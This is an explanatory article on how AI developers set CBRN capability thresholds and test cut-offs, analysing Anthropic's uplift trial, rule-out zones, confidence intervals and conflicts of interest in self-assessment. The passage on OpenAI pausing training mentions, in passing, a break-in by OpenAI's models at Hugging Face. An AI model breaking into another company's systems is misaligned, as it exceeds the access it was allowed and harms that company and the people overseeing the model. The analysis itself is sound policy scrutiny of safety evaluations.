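# How safety thresholds for CBRN capabilities in AI models can be set to produce a desired evaluation result

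## What CBRN capability thresholds are and what depends on them

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and refers to a class of weapons. In AI policy, CBRN capabilities are the abilities of an AI model that could help someone make these weapons. A CBRN capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. Developers describe the level in words and publish it in a safety framework, a company policy that sets the protections a model must have based on what it can do. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own framework, interprets it and can revise it.

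When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report that gives the results of the model's safety tests and says whether the company thinks the model has crossed a threshold. The developer can sell a model with ordinary protections if it is below the threshold, but otherwise has to wait until stronger ones are in place.

### The if-then structure

The frameworks grew out of conditional promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post that introduced the third version of Anthropic's policy, describes the original principle as an if-then commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of, say, biological ability, the company adds stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy). This lets a developer avoid heavy safeguards on models too weak to need them,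 and it gives outsiders a promise they can check later. But the commitment takes effect only once somebody decides that a model has exceeded the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires every model with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold to go through automated tests before release. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and deeper research. If the model has crossed the threshold that OpenAI calls High, the company may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The next threshold, Critical, requires safeguards during development as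 well. OpenAI had not worked out which safeguards would be sufficient at that level, so its rule is to halt further development until it has. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting the document, but the April 2025 text remains the latest published version.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach. The company calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them as the minimum set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. It has added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

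The commitments that follow from crossing a threshold are looser in the current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own plan for chemical and biological weapons is still fairly firm. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists the protections at these thresholds among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do.

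Even after a developer judges that its model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards it applies can depend on what other developers have released. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, stays more protective than that developer, and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind may judge that releasing its own model adds little risk if similarly capable models are already public with few protections.

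### The present wording

The table lists the thresholds side by side. Its entries for Google DeepMind use the paraphrase in a newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons: the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious catastrophic potential | Novel weapons: the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential |
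| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can carry a biological threat through its full production cycle "without human intervention" |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked level: the model could enable actors with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of CBRN attacks that cause "significant" harm | Critical level: the same actors and the same kind of risk, with "severe" harm |

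Developers nearly agree on the lower threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they are converging on "non-expert uplift" for biology. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated baseline, such as internet search.

Longer definitions clarify the short wordings. Anthropic defines a basic technical background as something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's baseline for novices is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

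These texts use words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "material" without specifying how much help a model must give to cross the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High threshold for leaving open whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two honest assessors could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

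The label CBRN also covers more than most of the thresholds do. Anthropic's current table has no row for radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI keeps both in a research category with no High or Critical level because, it says, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It does list CBRN as a risk category in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for legal compliance. Google DeepMind names all four categories. For chemical and biological risks, OpenAI gives biological tests priority and uses their results as indicators for both. In practice, much of the argument about CBRN thresholds is therefore about biology.

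### Anthropic's older labels

Anthropic's documents from different years use three sets of labels. Since October 2024, AI Safety Levels (ASLs) such as ASL-3 and ASL-4 have referred to packages of safeguards. CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 were capability thresholds. A model that reached CBRN-3 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, and one that reached CBRN-4 needed stronger safeguards, which Anthropic expected to be ASL-4.

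Anthropic's current thresholds are CB-1, for non-novel weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. CB-1 replaces CBRN-3 without the radiological and nuclear part, and still concerns people with basic technical training. CB-2 replaces CBRN-4 as the higher threshold but uses a different test. CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, whereas CB-2 depends on whether a model can substitute for a rare specialist. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026 and regards the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

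If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, work out the most worrying threats, and share policy recommendations with policymakers. Crossing CB-2 does not trigger a set of protections called ASL-4. Anthropic now uses ASL terms only for protections it already has, because it found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole, with security roughly at SL4, the second-highest of five levels that the think tank RAND defined for protecting model weights.

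### The evidence behind a verdict

Nobody can measure "significantly help" directly, since that would mean letting people try to build a weapon. Developers rely on four main kinds of substitute. Knowledge tests put questions to the model and can show whether it has information that a weapon-maker would need. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, and can show whether it can carry out a chain of steps without a person guiding each one. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model at length and can judge whether its advice is accurate, useful and hard to get elsewhere. Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who have only the baseline, and can show whether access changes what people manage to do.

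The trials come closest to measuring what the lower thresholds describe, but they are slow and need volunteers, so developers cannot easily repeat them for each release. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests on every covered model and reserves expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside assessments for what it calls deep dives.

All four depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A capable model scores low when testers do this carelessly. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on what users may later extract.

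An evaluation threshold is a score on a particular test that a developer takes as a sign that the model has, or has not, reached the capability threshold. OpenAI calls these "indicative thresholds" and says it sets them in advance. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", which may draw on expert opinion as well as scores. In all three frameworks, the final decision depends on human judgement as well as scores. OpenAI adds "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic goes further and says it cannot currently give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This flexibility is reasonable because a fixed test can miss a new danger or turn out to be flawed.

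### Who decides, and what a crossing costs

That person generally works for the developer. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models as a group. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' models. The officer also decides what the policy means and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

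OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its staff develop or adopt the tests, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends a verdict, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Accounts differ on who does the day-to-day testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. At Google DeepMind, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. Outsiders take part in some of this work, often at the developer's invitation, but the company decides the verdict.

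These people have a stake in the answer, because crossing a threshold requires protections that are expensive to build and maintain. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, controls on who may bypass the classifiers, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and tighter security for the model weights.

Thresholds can also delay development. A good public account of this concerns cyberattacks rather than CBRN weapons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The threshold accounts for only part of this delay and computing use, because OpenAI was responding both to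 signs that its model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability and to a break-in by OpenAI's models at another AI company, Hugging Face.

Sales also suffer, because a model on hold earns nothing while a rival's model is on the market, and a classifier strict enough to stop someone planning a poisoning will probably also block some legitimate chemists. Anthropic writes that its safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

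Reaching some thresholds burdens a developer more than reaching others, and the temptation to avoid finding that a model has reached one presumably grows with the burden. Anthropic already runs ASL-3 protections, so a finding that its next model also passes CB-1 adds little to its obligations. Under OpenAI's published text, a finding that a model has reached the Critical level for biology would stop development. If commercial pressure distorts any finding, it is more likely to be one about a higher threshold.

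None of this proves that any verdict is wrong. Companies also have a reason to be careful, since one whose model helped to cause a massacre would suffer for it. And they have practical reasons to evaluate their own models, because the staff who built a model know it best and few outsiders can safely receive a version with its safeguards removed. Still, a conflict of interest can affect a threshold without any bad faith. Under Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include updating the alert threshold. A threshold that triggers too early does need adjusting, but the people who adjust it already know which score triggered it. The new setting is therefore an after-the-fact threshold, meaning one that people choose or alter when they already know, or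 can guess, the result it will give.

Many of the documented cases are Anthropic's because it has published much of the available detail on such choices. Developers that publish less give critics less to examine, but their processes may be no better. The question for every developer is which of its choices let it reach the answer it prefers, knowingly or not, when it writes the threshold, picks and runs the tests, interprets the results and approves the release itself.

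## How a written threshold becomes a test score

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether two new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, needed the ASL-3 safeguards tied to its CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the models reports ten tests of biological ability, several with an evaluation threshold. Setting those thresholds required working out which scores would show that a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds.

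One of the ten was a human uplift trial, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with and without the model. Few developers have published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale technological risks, compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic. Amazon has also run one but was not among the seven. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight companies' biological tests published by the research institute Epoch AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear threshold for any particular test. Anthropic's trial is therefore the best public case to work through.

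To turn the written threshold into a score, a developer has to choose a threat model (an account of who might attack and how), a task to stand in for the attack, people to attempt the task, a baseline to compare them with, a measure of the difference, and a cut-off. The wording of CBRN-3 determines very few of these choices, so two careful teams could design trials that produce opposite results for the same model.

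### The task and the participants

CBRN-3 covered four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic concentrated on biological ones, especially those that could cause a pandemic. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. It relied on a US government agency for nuclear and radiological weapons, and that agency shares only high-level findings. The uplift trial therefore applies only to the biological part of the threshold.

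Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) outlines the attack that most worried the company, in which a non-expert works for weeks or months and asks the model dozens of questions. Anthropic keeps the full threat models internal. The trial substituted a writing exercise for this attack. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that covered the key steps.

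These substitutions probably affect the result in opposite directions. Two days give a model less time to help than several months would. But a written plan leaves out laboratory skill, materials and persistence after a failure, and a model may help much less with those. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

Each group had eight to ten people, whom Anthropic hired through SepalAI and Mercor, companies that supply workers for AI projects. One group had basic internet resources. The others also had a version of Claude without safeguards, along with its extended reasoning mode and research tool. Removing the safeguards makes sense in a capability test, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The system card does not describe the participants' education, but in a closely related trial Anthropic used people with backgrounds in science or engineering and no biology experience.

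An earlier trial shows how the choice of participants can matter. Anthropic tested both outside contractors and its own employees for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. The contractors averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while the employees averaged 27% and 57%. Because the employees did better in both conditions, the ratio of the two averages was about 2.1 for each group. Both groups would therefore have been about equally close to a cut-off stated as a ratio, but the employees would have been seven points closer to one stated as an average score with the model.

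### The scores and the cut-offs

In the trial of the two newer models, the control group averaged 25% ± 13%. People with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic divided each of these averages by the control group's to get uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic had two cut-offs. Its threat analysis indicated that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and that uplift of 5× or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar and that Opus 4 was close enough that it could not rule ASL-3 out. It released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards as a precaution and Sonnet 4 without them. (The trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably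 less capable than the final one, but the company did not expect further testing to change its conclusion.)

Under a literal reading of the 2.8× threshold, Opus 4 would have counted as acceptable. Anthropic was more cautious than the threshold required, which is some evidence that it was not using the threshold to avoid safeguards for this model, but also means that it did not decide by the threshold alone.

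### What a model would have to do to reach the bars

Ho and Berg noticed that the upper threshold looks strange, because a fivefold improvement on the control group's 25% average would be 125%. They allowed that the scale might go beyond 100%, since Anthropic does not state its range. But if 100% is the top mark, as it usually is, even a model that gave every participant a perfect plan could have reached only 4× in this trial.

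If the top mark is 100%, the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the control group's average. The table shows this maximum for several control averages. Anthropic did not make these calculations.

| Control group's average | Highest ratio any model could reach | Opus 4's ratio, given its 63% | Average a model needs to reach 2.8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 4.2 | 42% |
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 56% |
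| 22.5% | 4.4 | 2.8 | 63% |
| 25% (the actual result) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 70% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.1 | 84% |
| 36% | 2.8 | 1.8 | Just over 100% |

So whether Opus 4 fell above or below the lower bar depended heavily on the control group, which did not use the model. If that group had averaged below 22.5%, the same Opus 4 plans would have put the model above 2.8×. With eight to ten people in a group, chance alone could produce that shift of two and a half points. If the control group had averaged 36%, no model could have exceeded 2.8×, because even a perfect score would be less than 2.8 times the control average.

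Anything that raises the control group's score lowers the ratio, including more time, better-educated participants or easier marks. Suppose Deloitte had added easy items worth a tenth of the total marks, and everybody got them right. The control average would rise to 32.5% and the Opus 4 average to 66.7%. The ratio would drop from about 2.5 to about 2.1, even though the model's help with the hard parts would be the same. This example is hypothetical, but Deloitte did update the rubric between the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models.

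The unreachable 5× bar did less harm than it could have, because Anthropic was using the trial mainly to find out whether it could rule the threshold out, so only the 2.8× line affected the release. But a company that waited for a 5× result before adding safeguards would never have added them, and it could have cited a published number to justify this.

### What "raw uplift" of 0.8 means

The alternative form of the upper bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, is harder to assess because the system card does not define the term. If it means the difference between the two averages, which is the obvious reading, this bar was also impossible to meet, because a control average of 25% limits the difference to 0.75. Opus 4's difference was 0.38.

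Ho and Berg suggest a formula that fits the numbers better, though they find it less natural. It is the average with the model minus the control average, divided by the average with the model, which gives the share of the assisted score that would disappear without the model. A ratio of 5 gives exactly 0.8, so under this formula the two upper bars are equivalent. Opus 4 would score about 0.6, and a model that produced perfect plans would score 0.75, so neither bar could be reached.

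A third possibility is that the 0.8 in the later card is a garbled version of an earlier threshold. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it had pre-registered an average score of 80% among people with the model as a sign of ASL-3 capability. If the 0.8 means an average score, a model could reach it, and with a control average of 25% it would correspond to a ratio of 3.2. But the score and ratio thresholds would then conflict. If a model's users averaged 85%, the model would exceed the score threshold for significant added risk, but its ratio of 3.4 would fall well short of the ratio threshold.

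So the definition determines whether the trial could have shown that a model creates significant additional risk. One more sentence in the system card would have settled this, and that sentence seems unlikely to have helped a weapon-maker.

### Ratios, differences and base rates

Even a ratio that a model can reach leaves out the base rate, which is how often people succeed without the model. Going from 20% to 100% is a fivefold increase, and so is going from 0.1% to 0.5%. If 1,000 people attempt an attack, the model adds 800 successful attacks in the first case and four in the second.

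A difference has the opposite weakness, because it can make a serious increase look small. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is only 0.4 percentage points, but each success could be a catastrophe. To judge whether a risk is acceptable, one needs the success rates with and without the model, and some idea of how many people would try and how much harm they would do. Calling 2.8× acceptable therefore assumes an estimate of the existing risk. Nearly tripling an annual risk may be tolerable if it starts at one in a million, but surely not if it starts at one in a hundred. Anthropic writes that its best estimates of how test results translate into real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model", which presumably includes figures of this kind, but the card does not give them.

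Graders in the trial awarded marks for how close a plan came to a working solution, so a score of 63% is a share of the marks and doesn't directly measure the chance that the plan would work. A crude example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that an attack has ten essential steps, that each person's average score is their chance of getting any one step right, and that the steps are independent. Someone at 25% would get all ten right about once in a million tries, and someone at 63% about once in a hundred. The second person scores about 2.5 times as high but is about 10,000 times as likely to succeed.

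The error could also run the other way. If every plan contains a fatal mistake, every group's success rate is zero, no matter how many marks the rest of the plan earns. The critical failures in the trial are some evidence for this, but they are not entirely reassuring, because Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of them than the internet-only group. A reader who knows only that uplift was 2.53× cannot tell which possibility is closer to the truth.

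### The 2023 baseline

Uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. Anthropic measures success "relative to what could be achieved using tools available in 2023". The fixed date is useful because without it, a developer could compare each new model with its predecessor and never find a large jump. In this trial, people with Opus 4 scored 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4. Three successive steps of that size would multiply scores by almost 3.4, even though each step would be well below a 2.8× threshold.

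A fixed baseline has the disadvantage of counting help that attackers can already get elsewhere. By 2025 an attacker could choose among capable models from several companies, so a high ratio over 2023 tools did not mean that one more release would add much danger. A baseline of currently available models would measure the added danger better, but it would also let every developer justify its own release by citing the others' models.

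The control group only approximated a 2023 baseline. Its members used the internet as it was when they took part, and Anthropic does not say whether their search engines could return AI-written answers. If the internet had become more useful since 2023, the control average was too high, which made the ratio too low. A true 2023 average of 22% would have put Opus 4 above 2.8×.

There is also an error in the opposite direction, because capable chatbots already existed in 2023 and the control group had none. This error was probably small. Anthropic cites a similarly designed 2023 experiment that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans people made with language models and plans they made with the internet alone.

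Anthropic's other reason for using the internet as the baseline, given in the same article, is that a model's usefulness should be compared with "the most easily accessible alternative". In 2023 that was plausibly a search engine. For many people it is now another company's chatbot, so the two reasons no longer support the same control group.

### Where 2.8 and 5 came from

Anthropic published the cut-offs before the Claude 4 results, in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card of February 2025, and attributed them to "further threat analysis". It therefore did not invent them to fit Opus 4's result of 2.53, though this leaves open whether it set them before or after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own trial.

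That card, unlike the later one, also mentions that the analysis concerned uplift in a "real-world" trial, meaning one that would test practical skills and access to materials as well as planning. Anthropic then applied a similar cut-off to its writing exercise. It reasoned that this was conservative because text-based trials are substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios. If a model helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out, the writing exercise will overstate its real-world uplift, and the model will reach the cut-off early.

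This argument is sensible, but it assumes that ratios from the two kinds of trial are comparable, and the base rates make that doubtful. A novice with a search engine can get a quarter of the marks for a written plan, so a model can raise that score at most fourfold. The same novice's chance of actually making a weapon may be tiny, which leaves room for it to grow tenfold or a hundredfold. A model could therefore multiply real success by more than 5 and still produce a modest ratio on the written test. Whether the borrowed cut-off was conservative depends on how written scores relate to real success, and Anthropic writes that it is unsure about this.

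Critics have mostly complained that the cut-offs are unexplained. Ho and Berg write that a reader cannot tell where they came from. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objects that Anthropic attaches cut-offs to many tests but mostly does not explain what they mean or which tests its conclusion rests on. He calls two of the cut-offs "absurd", including one for the uplift trial.

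The other threshold is for a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic would have considered it reached if a model matched or beat experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17, which Anthropic judged to be well below the level of concern. But a model as good as the experts should beat them on roughly half the questions, and 17 out of 33 is slightly more than half. CBRN-3 was only about whether a model could significantly help a novice, so matching experts does not seem reassuring. Anthropic did warn that human grading made scores on this test unreliable.

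A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended high bars, arguing that current tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as keeping track of a long project, so a model that does well on them may still be of little practical use. Anthropic and the commenter agree that the tests are easier than reality. The commenter infers that the bar should be high to avoid false alarms, while Anthropic infers that a bar meant for reality will err on the safe side when applied to an easier test. Which inference is right depends on whether it is worse to miss a danger or to add an unnecessary safeguard, and a threat analysis alone cannot settle that.

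Anthropic appears never to have published the derivation. Its September 2025 article describes the trial at length and repeats the results without mentioning either cut-off. In its safeguards report, Anthropic writes that the risk of AI helping people to make CBRN weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". The figure of 2.8 looks more exact than anything Anthropic claims to know about that risk, and outsiders cannot check how much it would change if the expert guesses behind it changed. A rough number based on such guesses may well be better than none.

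Some more recent verdicts do not rest on a number like this. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model's uplift for chemical and biological weapons as "limited", with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of another 2026 model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross the higher threshold for novel weapons, but objects that the decision depends too much on subjective evaluations by a few experts. Dropping the ratio removes its arithmetic problems, but someone still has to decide how much help is significant, and outsiders have fewer figures for checking that decision.

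### Whether the tests measure the risk at all

Ho and Berg asked whether the developers' tests, taken together, give strong evidence that a language model can enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. They concluded that the tests make this danger plausible but don't give strong evidence of it. Because the danger is plausible, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in turning on its ASL-3 protections for Opus 4.

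Much of the evidence Ho and Berg examined came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can grade. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are cheap and allow comparisons between companies, but some are more closely connected to weapon-making than others. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, seemed to them like a science quiz. Part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg had more confidence in the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in difficult laboratory work and draws on knowledge that people usually pick up through experience.

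A low score on such a benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions omit obstacles found in the real task. By mid-2025, models scored highly on most of the public benchmarks. The virology test was a partial exception, and whether it counted as saturated depended on the choice of cut-off. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic considered the test saturated because its older model had already passed that figure. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Both positions are reasonable if they concern different uses of the test, which could no longer show that a model was weaker than experts but could still show that one model was stronger than another.

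The people most sceptical of AI-enabled biological attacks stress two obstacles that question-and-answer tests barely measure: the manual skill that comes only from laboratory practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. Ho and Berg take both obstacles seriously but doubt that they justify the scepticism. Expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories.

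Experiments in real laboratories would address at least the first obstacle. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. It found no uplift, but even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to make a difference. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical knowledge may be less of a barrier than many believe, but did not treat the pilot as strong evidence either way. It then co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum.

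Larger laboratory studies still require most of the same choices as a written trial. Ho and Berg point out that such a study could exaggerate the risk if its task is too simple, or if the organizers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It could also understate the risk, because volunteers have less time and less reason to persist than a determined attacker.

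## Who has to prove what: ruling a capability out, ruling it in, and the zone between

Anthropic's uplift trial had cut-offs at 2.8× and 5×, and a model could land between them. The cut-offs correspond to two kinds of test in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic uses a rule-out evaluation to establish that a model is below a capability threshold. If the model misses a performance target, Anthropic can be confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic uses a rule-in evaluation to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, so the model has to meet a higher bar by succeeding consistently on harder tasks. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations.

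The burden of proof matters most when a score falls in the middle zone, too high to rule a capability out and too low to rule it in. Such a score leads to stronger safeguards if the developer has to rule the capability out, but to an ordinary release if somebody has to rule it in.

### The long-form virology tasks

This happened with two of the tests in the same card, the long-form virology tasks. A model with software tools has to plan a long process from start to finish and get every part right to succeed. Anthropic set two thresholds before reaching its verdict. A score below 50% ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, a score above 80% ruled it in, and a score in between meant "additional evaluation".

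Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 on one task and 0.635 on the other, so it was in the middle zone on both. Anthropic correctly noted that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", but it had also written that it was trying to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. The relevant threshold for that purpose was 50%, and Sonnet 4 was above it on both tasks.

Anthropic did have other evidence. Sonnet 4's uplift ratio was only 1.70, and red-teamers from Deloitte found it about as dangerous as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released with ordinary protections. This can reasonably count as the additional evaluation, and the verdict on Sonnet 4 may well have been right. But Anthropic published no rule for when a model leaves the middle zone, and the red-teaming had no fixed threshold, so a reader can't tell what result would have kept Sonnet 4 there.

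Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72. Anthropic did not specify whether the rule required one score above 80% or both. If one was enough, Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and if both were needed, it was in the middle zone. Anthropic wrote that the scores increased its concern and concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3. The ambiguity did no harm in this case because Opus 4 got the stronger safeguards under either reading.

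The card for Claude Mythos 5, a much stronger model that Anthropic released in June 2026, no longer includes the 50% line. Anthropic now calls a score above 0.80 "notable" and gives no lower line. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91. The 0.77 was slightly below the 0.81 of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that skipped small steps for which the rubric gives marks. Anthropic did not treat the lower score as a real loss of ability, which seems sensible, but a model can evidently score below 0.80 on this test because its answers are too brief.

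### What it takes to rule something out

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that wants to show its new drug is not much worse than an existing one cannot do so by running a small trial and finding no significant difference, because small trials often miss real differences. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore expects the company to set a margin, the largest acceptable loss of benefit, before the trial. To pass this non-inferiority test, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference, not just the average, has to fall on the acceptable side of the margin.

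Ruling out a dangerous capability has the same form. The margin in Anthropic's trial was 2.8×, and a regulator who applied the drug standard would ask whether the upper end of the interval around a model's uplift ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic gave no intervals for the ratios, but one can estimate them from the averages and the ± figures in the card. The following calculation assumes nine people per group, since Anthropic reported eight to ten, and a normal distribution for the logarithm of the ratio. If *m* is a group's average and *s* is the standard error of that average, then

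standard error of log ratio ≈ √[(*s*/*m*)² for the model group + (*s*/*m*)² for the control group]

Multiplying the ratio by *e* to the power of 1.96 standard errors gives the upper end of the interval, and dividing by the same number gives the lower end.

The result depends on what the ± means. If it is a standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores vary, dividing it by three (the square root of nine) gives the standard error. If it is half the width of a 95% interval around the average, the divisor is 1.96 instead.

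| Model | Uplift ratio | 95% interval if ± is a standard deviation | 95% interval if ± is half of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.4 to 4.4 |

So the trial ruled out 2.8× for Sonnet 4 on one reading and failed to do so on the other. Anthropic does not define the ± where it reports these scores. Elsewhere in the card it gives Opus 4's rate of harmless responses as 98.43% ± 0.30%, and it refers to figures of this kind as margins of error. That ± cannot be a standard deviation, because pass-or-fail results with such an average have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If Anthropic used the symbol consistently, the less favourable column is the right one. But different teams ran the two sets of tests and may have used it differently. (If the ± were one standard error, Sonnet 4's upper bound would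 be about 5.3, but individual scores would then have to vary implausibly widely.)

The result also depends on the choice of confidence level. Drug regulators normally accept a 2.5% one-sided chance of error. Accepting 5% instead lowers Sonnet 4's upper bound in the less favourable column from 3.0 to 2.77, just under the margin.

On both readings, the Opus 4 trial neither ruled out a worrying level of uplift nor established one, because the upper bound is above 2.8 and the lower bound is far below 5. Anthropic reached the same conclusion without an interval, because it judged 2.53 "sufficiently close" to the line. This rough allowance for error was a good one in this case, but Anthropic never wrote down how close a result had to be for the allowance to apply.

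An interval rule would also give developers a reason to run bigger trials. A small trial would work against them because it widens the interval. When only the average counts, a trial with nine people serves a developer as well as one with ninety, and costs less. On the less favourable reading, 13 people per group instead of nine would have brought Sonnet 4's upper bound just below 2.8, assuming the same averages and spread.

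A well-known weakness of non-inferiority tests is that a careless trial can let a bad drug pass. If patients forget their pills or doctors measure the wrong thing, different drugs look alike. Regulators therefore want reasons to believe that the trial could have detected a difference. Uplift trials need the same check, because too little time, unmotivated participants or a task that people can already do without help will all move the ratio towards 1, and a narrow interval does not rule these problems out. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, whose control group did surprisingly well, was an example.

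### When models pass the rule-out tests

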